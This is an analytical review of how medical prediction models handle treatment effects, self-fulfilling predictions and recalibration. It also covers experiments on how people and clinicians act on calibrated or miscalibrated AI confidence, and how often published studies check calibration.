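*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) examines three common ways of dealing with treatment when building a model. None reliably gives the risk without treatment.

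The simplest approach is to ignore treatment when developing the model. The model then predicts risk under "current care", meaning whatever doctors did for similar patients in the past. QRISK3, a British heart-risk calculator, works this way, so a person may get a low prediction because similar people later started statins. In the 1990s, researchers hoped to use a pneumonia model to decide which patients could safely stay at home. The model predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma because hospitals had treated such patients intensively. Sending them home would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

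Developers can also include treatment as a predictor. The New Zealand model PREDICT estimates an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years for an example patient, a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs. If the user changes only the drug entry to "no", her predicted risk falls to 8%. This is probably because people who take these drugs have often had high blood pressure for years, a history the model does not include, rather than because the drugs are harming her.

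Finally, developers can use data from only treated patients or only untreated ones. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had been on the machine, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whom to put on it.

### The statin study

Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, tried to directly measure the risk without statins. They followed 193,885 members of the Kaiser Permanente health system in southern California for ten years from 2013. None had cardiovascular disease or diabetes at the start or had received statins in the previous two years. During the study, 49% filled at least one statin prescription.

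The table shows the results for patients with a predicted risk between 7.5% and 10%. Each column covers a different set of patients, because the two models put different people in that range.

| | PREVENT | PCE |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 8.6% | 8.7% |
| Observed, all patients | 8.1% | 4.5% |
| Observed, no statin during follow-up | 13.5% | 8.3% |
| Observed, at least one statin prescription | 6.1% | 3.0% |

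PREVENT's predictions were close to the observed frequency overall but far too low for people who took no statins. The older PCE greatly overestimated risk overall but came close for people without statins, except at predicted risks of 10% or more, where they predicted that 17.0% would have events and 13.3% did. Lee and colleagues conclude that the PCE better reflect a patient's risk without statins, and that relying on PREVENT could leave people undertreated.

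The design does not support that conclusion, because it sorts patients by what happened after the prediction. Someone who has a heart attack in the second year, before any prescription, counts as never having taken statins. A patient who starts statins in the eighth year counts as a user, but must have avoided a heart attack until then. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that selecting patients by later treatment causes this problem, known as immortal time bias.

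The bias can be large. About 73% of the patients in the PREVENT column took statins. If statins had no effect, and first prescriptions and events were both spread evenly over the ten years, about 18% of non-users would have had events, compared with 4% of users. If every user had instead started within the first two years, the figures would have been about 10% and 7%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that users and non-users probably differed in other ways too, since doctors did not prescribe statins at random.

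Statin trials allow a rough check that doesn't compare the two groups. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment* (Xu, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) uses an estimate from trials that statins lower cardiovascular risk by 25%. If everyone in the PREVENT column had taken statins for all ten years, the risk without them would have been 8.1%/0.75, or 10.8%. The true risk without statins should be lower, because 27% took none and few users took them for most of the study. PREVENT's 8.6% is therefore plausible as a risk without statins, but 13.5% is too high. The same calculation for the PCE gives at most 6.0%, well below the predicted 8.7%.

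By this estimate, PREVENT was closer than the PCE to the risk without statins, though Lee and colleagues concluded the opposite. Stronger statins would raise both limits, but the PCE would be right only if statins had nearly halved the risk of everyone in that column.

### A model that looks better because it does harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit more.

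Suppose 500 patients have fast-growing tumours and 500 have slow-growing ones, and radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 40% in the first group but does not change it in the second. The table compares this model with a hypothetical one that benefits patients because doctors use it to give a heart drug to the higher-risk half of another 1,000 people.

| | Radiotherapy, before | Radiotherapy, after | Heart drug, before | Heart drug, after |
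|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets treatment | everyone | slow-growing tumours | no one | higher-risk half |
| Predicted frequency in the two halves | 60%, 40% survive | 60%, 40% survive | 10%, 30% have an attack | 10%, 30% have an attack |
| Observed frequency | 60%, 40% | 60%, 20% | 10%, 30% | 10%, 15% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Result of the change | | 100 more deaths | | 75 fewer heart attacks |

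The harmful model's AUC rises because the patients predicted to do badly now do even worse, while the helpful model's AUC falls because treatment brings the two halves' outcomes closer together. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the harmful model and might drop the helpful one. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that a harmful model's AUC could rise by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

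A calibration check detects both changes, because fewer cancer patients survive and fewer people have heart attacks than predicted. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) explains when such a gap can serve as an estimate of a treatment's effect. The main condition is that the model would have stayed calibrated if the patients had received the old treatment, so nothing else that affects the outcome can have changed.

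If the hospital recalibrates the radiotherapy model to close the gap, the model will predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. It will then be perfectly calibrated and have a higher AUC than before, and the new prediction will seem to justify withholding treatment.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO. If a hospital refuses ECMO to everyone with a predicted survival below 10%, patients who have had stem-cell transplants may never get it. Their survival may then fall, and the hospital will not notice if improvements to the machine would have made it worthwhile for them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that such a prediction can stop doctors from learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient who would have died anyway, the death still seems to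 confirm their prediction.

### Calibrated before and after

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is calibrated on past patients and stays calibrated once it guides treatment, then for every kind of patient, either the treatment is the same as before or treatment has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

The proof compares each group's event rate before and after the model comes into use. Count treatment as 1 and no treatment as 0. Then

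change in event rate = (new treatment − old treatment) × (event rate if treated − event rate if untreated).

If the model's prediction equals the group's event rate both before and after doctors act on it, the event rate hasn't changed, so either the change in the share of patients treated or the effect of treatment must be zero. Neither is zero for the cancer patients with fast-growing tumours. The share treated falls from 100% to zero, and their survival rate is 20 percentage points higher with treatment, so their survival rate falls by 20 points and the model can't stay calibrated.

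Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove the theorem for a hospital that has only two kinds of patient, used to treat everyone or no one, and now uses the model to select one kind for treatment. They also assume that the model fits the past data exactly and that the mix of patients stays the same.

Part of the result holds however many kinds of patient there are. A calibrated model's predictions add up to the expected number of events. If the model is calibrated both before and after it is put to use, and each prediction goes to as many patients after as before, the expected number of events stays the same.

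A model can still be useful when the number of events stays the same. If the hospital had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would not have changed and the model would have remained calibrated, but 500 people would have avoided a burdensome treatment. This is consistent with the theorem, because the treatment had no effect on their survival, but it would be wrong to call the model "not useful". Predictions can also help people prepare for events they cannot prevent, as rain forecasts do.

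Concluding that nothing has changed can also be wrong when patients with the same prediction respond differently to treatment. If treatment lowers the risk of half of them from 30% to 20% and raises the risk of the other half from 30% to 40%, the observed frequency stays at 30% even though every patient's risk has changed.

A useful model can also seem calibrated both before and after deployment because its effect is too small to detect. Suppose a model leads an extra 20% of patients with a 10% risk to take a drug that lowers risk by a quarter. The observed frequency falls by only half a percentage point. Measuring that frequency to within half a point takes about 14,000 patients with that prediction. A change in the patients can also hide a benefit, for instance if new patients are sicker in ways the model doesn't record. A hospital therefore shouldn't discard a model just because it passed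 both calibration checks.

### When no prediction can come true

Suppose a group's ten-year risk of heart disease is 9% without statins and 6.75% with them, and doctors prescribe statins when the predicted risk is above 7.5%. No single prediction for the group can then match the observed frequency, because 6.75% of the patients develop heart disease if the prediction is above 7.5% and they get statins, while 9% develop it if the prediction is 7.5% or less and they go untreated.

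According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that calibrated forecasts can exist even if people react. Perdomo proved that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently, even when a small change in the forecast causes a sudden change in behaviour, as long as the algorithm can choose forecasts at random.

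For the statin patients, the algorithm could predict a risk of 7.51% for two thirds of them and 7.5% for the rest. Overall, 7.5% would have events, so the predictions would be calibrated unless someone checked the two groups separately. But a third of the patients would go without statins, although their untreated risk of 9% is above the threshold.

Perdomo agrees that calibration is not enough here. In his example, the chance of an event is always one percentage point from the announced probability, in the direction of 50%. A forecaster who announces about 50% is nearly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. One who announces 0% has a score of 0.01, because the announcement makes the event rare. That would be welcome if the event were a heart attack. But announcing 100% gives the same score by making the event almost certain, so the Brier score does not show which forecast is better for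 people.

### The case against reflexive recalibration

If a hospital recalibrates its heart model on patients who took statins, the model will predict 6.75% for the next patients like them. That is below the threshold for treatment, so they will not get statins, and 9% of them will have events. The next recalibration will raise the prediction to 9%, and treatment will resume. Each recalibration fits the latest records, but every second one leads the hospital to wrongly withhold statins.

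To show why the cause of an error matters, *Against reflexive recalibration* uses the example of a model of cancer recurrence, built at Hospital A and miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists examine tumours differently. Which version other hospitals should use depends on how their own pathologists work:

- If Hospital A's method is the usual one, most hospitals should use the original model.
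- If Hospital B's method is the usual one, most should use the recalibrated model.
- If both are common, each hospital should use the version that matches its own method.
- If there is a third common method, hospitals that use it need a third version.
- If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, even Hospital B should keep the original.

Swaminathan and colleagues also collected published cases and sorted them by cause. They give remedies only for the pathology example, so the last column below applies their reasoning to the other cases.

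| Cause | Published case | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical practice | A prostate cancer model predicted risks that were too low after doctors began taking 12 tissue samples instead of six | Refit the model to the new procedure |
| Behaviour | A heart model predicted risks that were too high, perhaps because people now eat less salt and trans fat | Update the baseline risk with recent data |
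| Data collection | Research staff recorded all family history of prostate cancer, but clinics recorded mainly the serious cases | Record it the same way, or use a model built on clinic records |
| Where the model is used | A model of irregular heart rhythm, built on the general public, predicted risks that were too low for stroke patients in a hospital | Refit it for stroke patients |
| Definitions | Two studies defined cardiovascular disease differently | Use the same definition, then check calibration again |
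| Effects of predictors | Weight and cholesterol had different links to dementia in an older population | Re-estimate those effects, since changing the intercept did not help |

Another case in the paper is a model that overestimated the risk of heart disease and diabetes, partly because more people had started taking statins and blood pressure drugs. Lowering its predictions would make them match the new records, but it would be a mistake if doctors use the model to decide who should start those drugs, because they need to know a patient's risk without the drugs.

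Swaminathan and colleagues also doubt that every hospital can check every model on its own patients. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of these units have fewer than five beds. Hospitals with too few patients to test a model themselves would benefit from knowing that it fails where clinics record family history differently.

Their argument is weaker when nobody can find the cause. The malnutrition model at Mount Sinai was 19 points off on average, and leaving it unchanged would also have been a decision. A provisional correction seems reasonable here if the hospital knows that its treatment of these patients did not cause the gap and keeps looking for the cause. Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration after an investigation, and say that even a partial understanding of the cause can help.

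### Checking the risk under a stated treatment

A model can instead predict risk under a stated treatment, such as a patient's risk if they take no statins for ten years. Researchers can check these predictions using ordinary records if they know why some patients got the treatment and others didn't.

Suppose a model predicts that each of 1,000 patients has a 20% risk of an event if untreated, which is right on average. Half are frail, with a risk of 30%, and half are fit, with a risk of 10%. Doctors treat 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the fit ones. That leaves 100 frail and 400 fit patients untreated, and 70 of these 500 have the event, or 14%. The prediction seems too high because most of the frail patients are missing from the untreated group. Researchers can correct this by counting each untreated frail patient five times and each untreated fit patient 1.25 times, which restores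 the original mix and gives 20%. This works only if the records show who was frail.

If a model predicts each patient's risk with and without treatment, *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (2025) recommends checking the calibration of both predictions. Researchers compare the predicted risk with treatment to outcomes in treated patients, and the predicted risk without treatment to outcomes in untreated patients. In a randomised trial, they can do this without weighting.

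*Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* draws on the records of nearly three million British patients, about 6% of whom started statins during follow-up. Among patients who did not start them, a model that ignored statins underestimated risk. Its calibration intercept was 0.110, which means the true odds were about 12% higher than predicted. A model that accounted for statins had an intercept of 0.003. Like the Kaiser study, this check has the weakness of selecting patients by what they did later.

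At repeated visits, a model may also count a treatment's benefit twice. For example, if a drug has lowered a patient's blood pressure from 140 to 130, a model that includes both the drug and the current blood pressure may lower the predicted risk once for the drug and again for the lower reading. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, avoid this by keeping the blood pressure from before treatment in the model.

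Sperrin and colleagues tested several such models on four million British patients. One that could handle many treatments was off by about 0.5 percentage points on average. Splitting it into an ordinary prediction for the first visit and a separate estimate of later treatment effects reduced the average error to 0.1 points. However, the method assumes that if two treatments change blood pressure and other risk factors by the same amount, those changes have the same effect on heart disease. Good calibration on recorded outcomes is not enough to confirm this assumption.

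### Hold-out groups and trials

A hospital can also keep a hold-out set of patients who receive standard care whatever the model predicts, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes. Their outcomes show whether the model is still calibrated for standard care, and the hospital can use them to update the model safely. They don't show the risk without treatment, because standard care often includes treatment. Hold-out sets can also be hard to justify once doctors believe that the model helps.

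Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a way to test whether predictions affect outcomes before building a model. Researchers randomly give each person a high or low prediction, then compare the two groups' outcomes. If all the statin patients given high predictions took statins and none of those given low predictions did, the paper's formula would call for about 1,100 people per group. That sample would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference, and an 80% chance would take about 2,200 per group. If the prediction changed treatment for only one person in five, the formula would call for about 30,000 per group.

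The test can also miss effects that help some people and harm others equally. The more serious problem is ethical, because a random prediction may lead a doctor to withhold treatment from someone who needs it. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that such tests may be unethical in some settings, which is one reason they want the tests to involve few people.

Van Geloven et al. and van Amsterdam et al. both recommend testing the whole policy in a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which hospitals or doctors get the model, then compare the outcomes of all their patients. Randomising individual patients would be less reliable, because a doctor who sees predictions for some patients may start treating the others differently. Comparing one hospital before and after it adopts a model is also less reliable, because other treatments may have changed at the same time.

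Cluster trials need more patients because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. With 200 patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, a cluster trial needs about three times as many patients as one that randomises individuals. In the statin example, it would need about 6,700 patients per group instead of 2,200, even if every doctor followed the model.

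Between trials, a hospital can record each prediction, the treatment that followed, its start date and the outcome. If the observed frequency falls below the predictions, the hospital can check for a rise in the number of patients treated before concluding that the model overestimates risk.

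## Experiments with people who act on predicted probabilities

The "no regrets" and "no surprises" guarantees assume that users act on each predicted probability exactly as stated. In experiments, people seldom do. They tend to underweight a 90% prediction when making choices, and professionals often ignore a prediction that conflicts with their own judgment.

### How people weigh a 90% prediction

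In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues tested whether recalibrating a neural network changes what people do with its predictions. In one task, 150 American online workers imagined planning an outdoor activity. For each of 20 days, they saw the predicted chance of rain, rated how likely they were to cancel, and then learned whether it had rained. In the other, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. They gained or lost up to ten cents per loan.

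Each participant saw one of five versions of the predictions. The first was the network's raw predictions, and the second was the same predictions after isotonic regression. The third and fourth adjusted each of these for the way people perceive probabilities. The fifth paired adjusted predictions with random outcomes.

The adjustment comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between risky options. People's choices tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A common formula for the weight is

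w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, an estimate for Americans. For a prediction of 90%, 0.9^0.71 is 0.928 and 0.1^0.71 is 0.195, so

w(0.9) = 0.928/(0.928 + 0.195)^1.408 ≈ 0.79.

The adjustment reverses this, so an event with a calibrated probability of 79% should appear as about 90% (94% by the paper's approximate formula). At the low end, 5% gets a weight of about 11%, so a doctor with a 10% threshold might treat a patient whose calibrated risk is only 5%.

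Isotonic regression lowered the expected calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans, but it hardly changed the correlation between the predictions and what participants did. Adding the adjustment to the calibrated predictions raised that correlation significantly in both tasks. Trust ratings did not differ significantly among the four versions with real outcomes. However, each version had only 30 or 35 people, so the experiments would probably not have detected a difference smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations.

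A higher correlation doesn't mean better decisions. Someone who becomes steadily more likely to cancel as the forecast rises can have a perfect correlation even if every forecast is 20 points too high. The adjustment also pushes predictions towards 0% and 100%, and people may respond more consistently to predictions that are further apart. The version with random outcomes had the same spread but a lower correlation, perhaps because its participants could see after each scenario that the predictions were useless. Nizri and colleagues did not compare the bonuses that loan officers earned with each version, which would have tested more directly whether their decisions improved.

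The adjusted predictions are also no longer calibrated, so they would mislead anyone who took them at face value. Kahneman and Tversky described w(p) as the weight a person gives a probability when making a choice, which can differ from what the person believes the probability is.

### Whether people notice miscalibration

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured the quality of decisions. Their 126 participants guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three randomly assigned groups, and only its stated confidence differed between them.

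| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

An average error of ten points in either direction therefore lowered accuracy by about five points. Participants followed more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more right advice from the underconfident one. Only 26% of the first group and 29% of the second noticed the miscalibration, and all three groups rated their trust in the AI about the same.

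In a second experiment, another 126 people practised with feedback on each answer and learned whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then recognised the problem. They followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often but also rejected its right advice more often. Their final accuracy did not improve, so warning users about miscalibration was a poor substitute for correcting it.

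Feedback worked much better in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026). The 200 participants judged whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour of dot, and learned the answer after each of 50 trials. Between the first ten trials and the last ten, their accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never really learned the pattern.

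These participants could not rely on their own judgment, because the numbers of dots were secretly equal. People judging photographs could respond to a warning by trusting themselves too much, which may explain why the two experiments gave different results. The dot task was also easier than most real ones. The distributions that Li and Steyvers used imply that, even in the "standard" condition, answers with 60% confidence were right about 96% of the time. Participants could do well by learning a single cut-off, as a bank with good records can.

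Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with "calibrated" confidence and by two points after "miscalibrated" advice. But the researchers called a single answer calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. A perfectly calibrated AI is wrong on a fifth of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, and this definition would count all of those wrong answers as miscalibrated. The experiment is good evidence that people follow confident advice even when it is wrong, but it did not compare a calibrated AI with a miscalibrated one.

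### Accuracy on similar cases

A hospital could instead tell doctors how often an AI has been right about similar patients. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends this to designers of clinical systems. It cites a study of 272 people in which showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) is the original report of the experiment, in which members of the American public judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right about 32 of the 40. To measure its accuracy on similar cases, the researchers trained a decision tree that grouped people by how often the AI was right about them. The AI's accuracy within a group is an observed frequency, so it resembles a confidence score corrected by binning.

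The table shows average scores and the odds of following the AI's advice, relative to people who saw only its prediction. The last two columns split the AI's errors by whether the displayed confidence or accuracy on similar cases was below or above 80%.

| What participants saw | Score | AI right | AI wrong, display low | AI wrong, display high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
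| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Prediction and similar-case accuracy | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Ordinary confidence scores did at least as well as similar-case accuracy, a result that Gurney and colleagues leave out of their abstract. When the AI was wrong but confident, seeing similar-case accuracy made people *more* likely to follow its advice than seeing the prediction alone, although the researchers describe similar-case accuracy in the abstract as especially valuable in those cases. Confidence scores had a larger effect in the same direction, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

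The evidence against stating overall accuracy is also weaker than it seems. The group that saw similar-case accuracy scored only 1.9 points higher than the group that saw overall accuracy, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Both significant improvements were relative to the group without an AI, which the researchers recruited separately rather than by random assignment. The experiment suggests that information about each case can help, but it could not show which kind is best.

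### Clinicians

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which an AI's predictions did not help professional radiologists on average, although additional information about the patients did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own observations. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each put the chance of a disease at 75% because of the same shadow on an X-ray. The AI's agreement adds almost nothing, so the chance is still about 75%. Someone who starts from even odds and counts the two opinions as separate evidence multiplies odds of 3 to 1 by 3 to 1 and gets 9 to 1, or 90%. In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can overcome these errors, a case should usually go to the AI alone or a radiologist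 alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

Dermatologists were even more reluctant to change their minds in an online experiment reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They switched to the AI's answer only 10% of the time when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and they kept their first answer 86% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

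In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, reviewed breast ultrasound images with an AI system. They trusted the AI less and agreed with it less often when its confidence was low. The researchers did not assign confidence at random, so this may be partly because low-confidence images were harder to read. The paper's abstract also contradicts its results section on the effect of high confidence. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a Japanese study of 20 physicians, tested an added step meant to help physicians judge when to trust the AI. The group given this step got 41.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 46% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

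These studies show that good predictions can fail to improve decisions because of how clinicians use them. None of the studies compared calibrated and miscalibrated versions of the same predictions, so they can't show how much recalibration would help clinicians.

### When the user has other information

A calibrated prediction can also lead to poor decisions by a doctor who makes no obvious mistake. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved this for users who, if they would treat one patient, would also treat another for whom their own confidence, the AI's, or both were higher.

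In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 250 belong in each cell of this table, which gives the share who will have the event without treatment:

| | AI predicts 40% | AI predicts 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is not worried | 10% | 58% |
| Doctor is worried | 70% | 62% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's worry is informative too. This pattern could arise if an examination reveals a lot about the patients with a 40% prediction and little about the others. With a threshold of 65%, the doctor should treat only the worrying patients with a 40% prediction. But a doctor who treats them will naturally also treat the worrying patients with a 60% prediction. Treating both groups is the best policy the rule allows, and it achieves only 40% of the possible benefit.

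Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose aligning the AI's predictions with the user's own confidence. In an aligned system, the event rate never falls when the AI's confidence and the user's confidence both rise. Multicalibration achieves this if cases are grouped by the user's level of confidence. The doctor first states how worried they are, and the system then gives a prediction calibrated for patients who worry the doctor that much. In the example, the four predictions become 10%, 58%, 70% and 62%, and the doctor can compare each one with the threshold.

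They also proved that if the event rate falls by no more than α where it should rise, some policy that follows the rule has an average payoff within α × (B + 1.5H) of the best, where B and H are the benefit and harm that set the threshold. Alignment requires outcome data for every level of the user's confidence, and a correction fitted to one doctor may not suit another.

The evidence that alignment helps in practice is mixed. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people in four tasks. People with AI advice had a higher AUC than the AI alone only when identifying cities, the task with the best alignment. But they nearly matched the AI's AUC when guessing incomes, the task with the worst alignment (79.9% against 80.0%), and fell well short of it when dating paintings, where alignment was better (82.0% against 86.7%).

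Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran a more direct test in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. They recruited 703 people for a card game in which they guessed whether a card drawn from a pile of 65 was red or black. Participants saw 21 of the cards, made a guess, saw the AI's calibrated probability and could then change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. Among participants whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

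That comparison changed people's own information along with the alignment. When the researchers kept the same bias in the cards and realigned only the AI's predictions, final guesses improved by about two points. The theorem can't explain the larger difference either, because the best policy that follows the rule would have done almost equally well in every group. Alignment may instead make a good policy easier to learn, and *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment can speed up this learning.

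### Conflicting results and real stakes

Exaggerated confidence reduced accuracy in the city-photograph experiment, but Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou found in a 2022 paper that it could improve people's decisions. Both results are plausible. Someone who gives advice half its proper weight on the log-odds scale treats a 70% prediction as 60%, so showing them 84% would lead them to treat it as 70%. The same exaggeration would harm someone who already gives the advice full weight, and it would make the AI's wrong answers more persuasive to everyone.

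Studies also disagree about how much people respond to an AI's confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions with an AI's help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. People's confidence in themselves may matter more. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet they were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its answers. Each extra point of confidence in their own first answer lowered their odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%.

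Results from the public may not carry over to professionals. The dermatologists switched to correct advice less often than members of the public did when identifying the period of a painting. But experts can still follow bad advice. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with help from an AI that displayed its uncertainty. When the AI's prediction was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses.

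Laboratory tasks also have much smaller stakes. A right answer about the dots earned one cent, and the loan officers' average bonus was 31 cents. The loan task penalised both kinds of mistake equally, which implies a threshold of 50%, whereas a doctor deciding on a biopsy may have a threshold of 10%. Participants in the dot experiment learned to correct for miscalibration because they saw 50 outcomes in about nine minutes. Doctors who use a ten-year heart-risk model don't get feedback that quickly.

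## How often calibration is checked, and what rules require

A doctor who rarely learns how patients fared has to trust that someone else compared the model's predictions with outcomes. Many published studies of medical prediction models omit that comparison, although most report how well the model ranks patients. Banks that set their capital using their own default probabilities are legally required to compare those probabilities with actual defaults. The general rules for medical devices and high-risk AI contain no equivalent requirement.

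### What reviews of published studies have found

*Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 56 models that had reached clinical use. It lists an AUC for 52 of them (93%) but a calibration check during development for only 18 (32%). Fifteen models were externally validated, and 40% of those validations covered calibration. Only seven models were updated after deployment, at least four of them by recalibration.

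Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, found a smaller gap in 75 studies of patients with sepsis. They could extract an AUC from 64 studies (85%), and 38 (51%) reported calibration. They counted a study as reporting calibration even if it gave only a Brier score or a general statement about calibration.

Four other reviews counted calibration checks. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* covers AI models for kidney disease, *Before Sepsis Strikes* covers sepsis after major abdominal surgery, and *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia* covers a loss of muscle that mainly affects older people. *Reporting of external validation studies needs improvement*, by Whittle, Legha and colleagues, covers cancer models published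 in June and July 2023.

| Review | What it counted | Calibration assessed |
|---|---|---|
| *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* | 169 studies | 12 (7%) |
| *Before Sepsis Strikes* | 45 studies | 9 (20%) |
| Saelmans and colleagues | 56 models in clinical use, at development | 18 (32%) |
| *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia* | 28 studies | 10 (36%) |
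| Mazza and colleagues | 75 studies | 38 (51%) |
| Whittle and colleagues | 89 studies with an external validation | 57 (64%) |

The percentages differ partly because the reviews counted different things. Whittle and colleagues looked for calibration only in studies that tested a model on outside data, which excluded 198 of the 287 cancer studies they found. The 57 studies that assessed calibration are 20% of all 287, though some of the excluded studies may have checked it on their own data. Three of the 12 kidney studies used Brier scores, which depend on resolution as well as calibration.

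According to *Tufts PACE Clinical Predictive Model Registry*, papers on cardiovascular predictive models became more likely to report discrimination between 1990 and 2015, but there was no significant change in how often they reported calibration.

All these counts show how often researchers reported a check, but not whether the model passed. A Hosmer–Lemeshow test on 200 patients can count as much as a calibration curve drawn from 100,000. The counts also miss unpublished checks, which may include a vendor's private tests or a hospital's monthly monitoring. Reviewers can overlook published checks too, such as the calibration plots that Wong and colleagues put in a supplement. The reviews are therefore good evidence that readers of a typical study can't judge a model's calibration, but weak evidence about how many models in use are miscalibrated.

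### Guidelines for researchers

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a medical prediction model should report. These include every measure used to evaluate performance (for example, calibration, discrimination and clinical utility), confidence intervals, results for key subgroups, and details of any recalibration. But the guideline does not prescribe how to evaluate a model, so researchers who measured only the AUC could satisfy the item on performance measures by saying so.

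Journals can require authors to follow TRIPOD+AI, but it has no legal force, and compliance is inconsistent. None of the 28 sarcopenia studies met every item that applied to it, and the best met 42 out of 50. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that no study in its sample justified its sample size. The original 2015 version of the guideline already included that requirement, so the newness of TRIPOD+AI doesn't excuse the omission.

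*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of such studies. One of its questions is whether researchers evaluated performance appropriately, "for example, calibration, discrimination, and net benefit". An answer of "no" is a warning, but it doesn't automatically mean the study is rated at high risk of bias. Another question is whether developers who increased the proportion of cases with a rare event then recalibrated the model, a correction the Kawasaki disease model needed.

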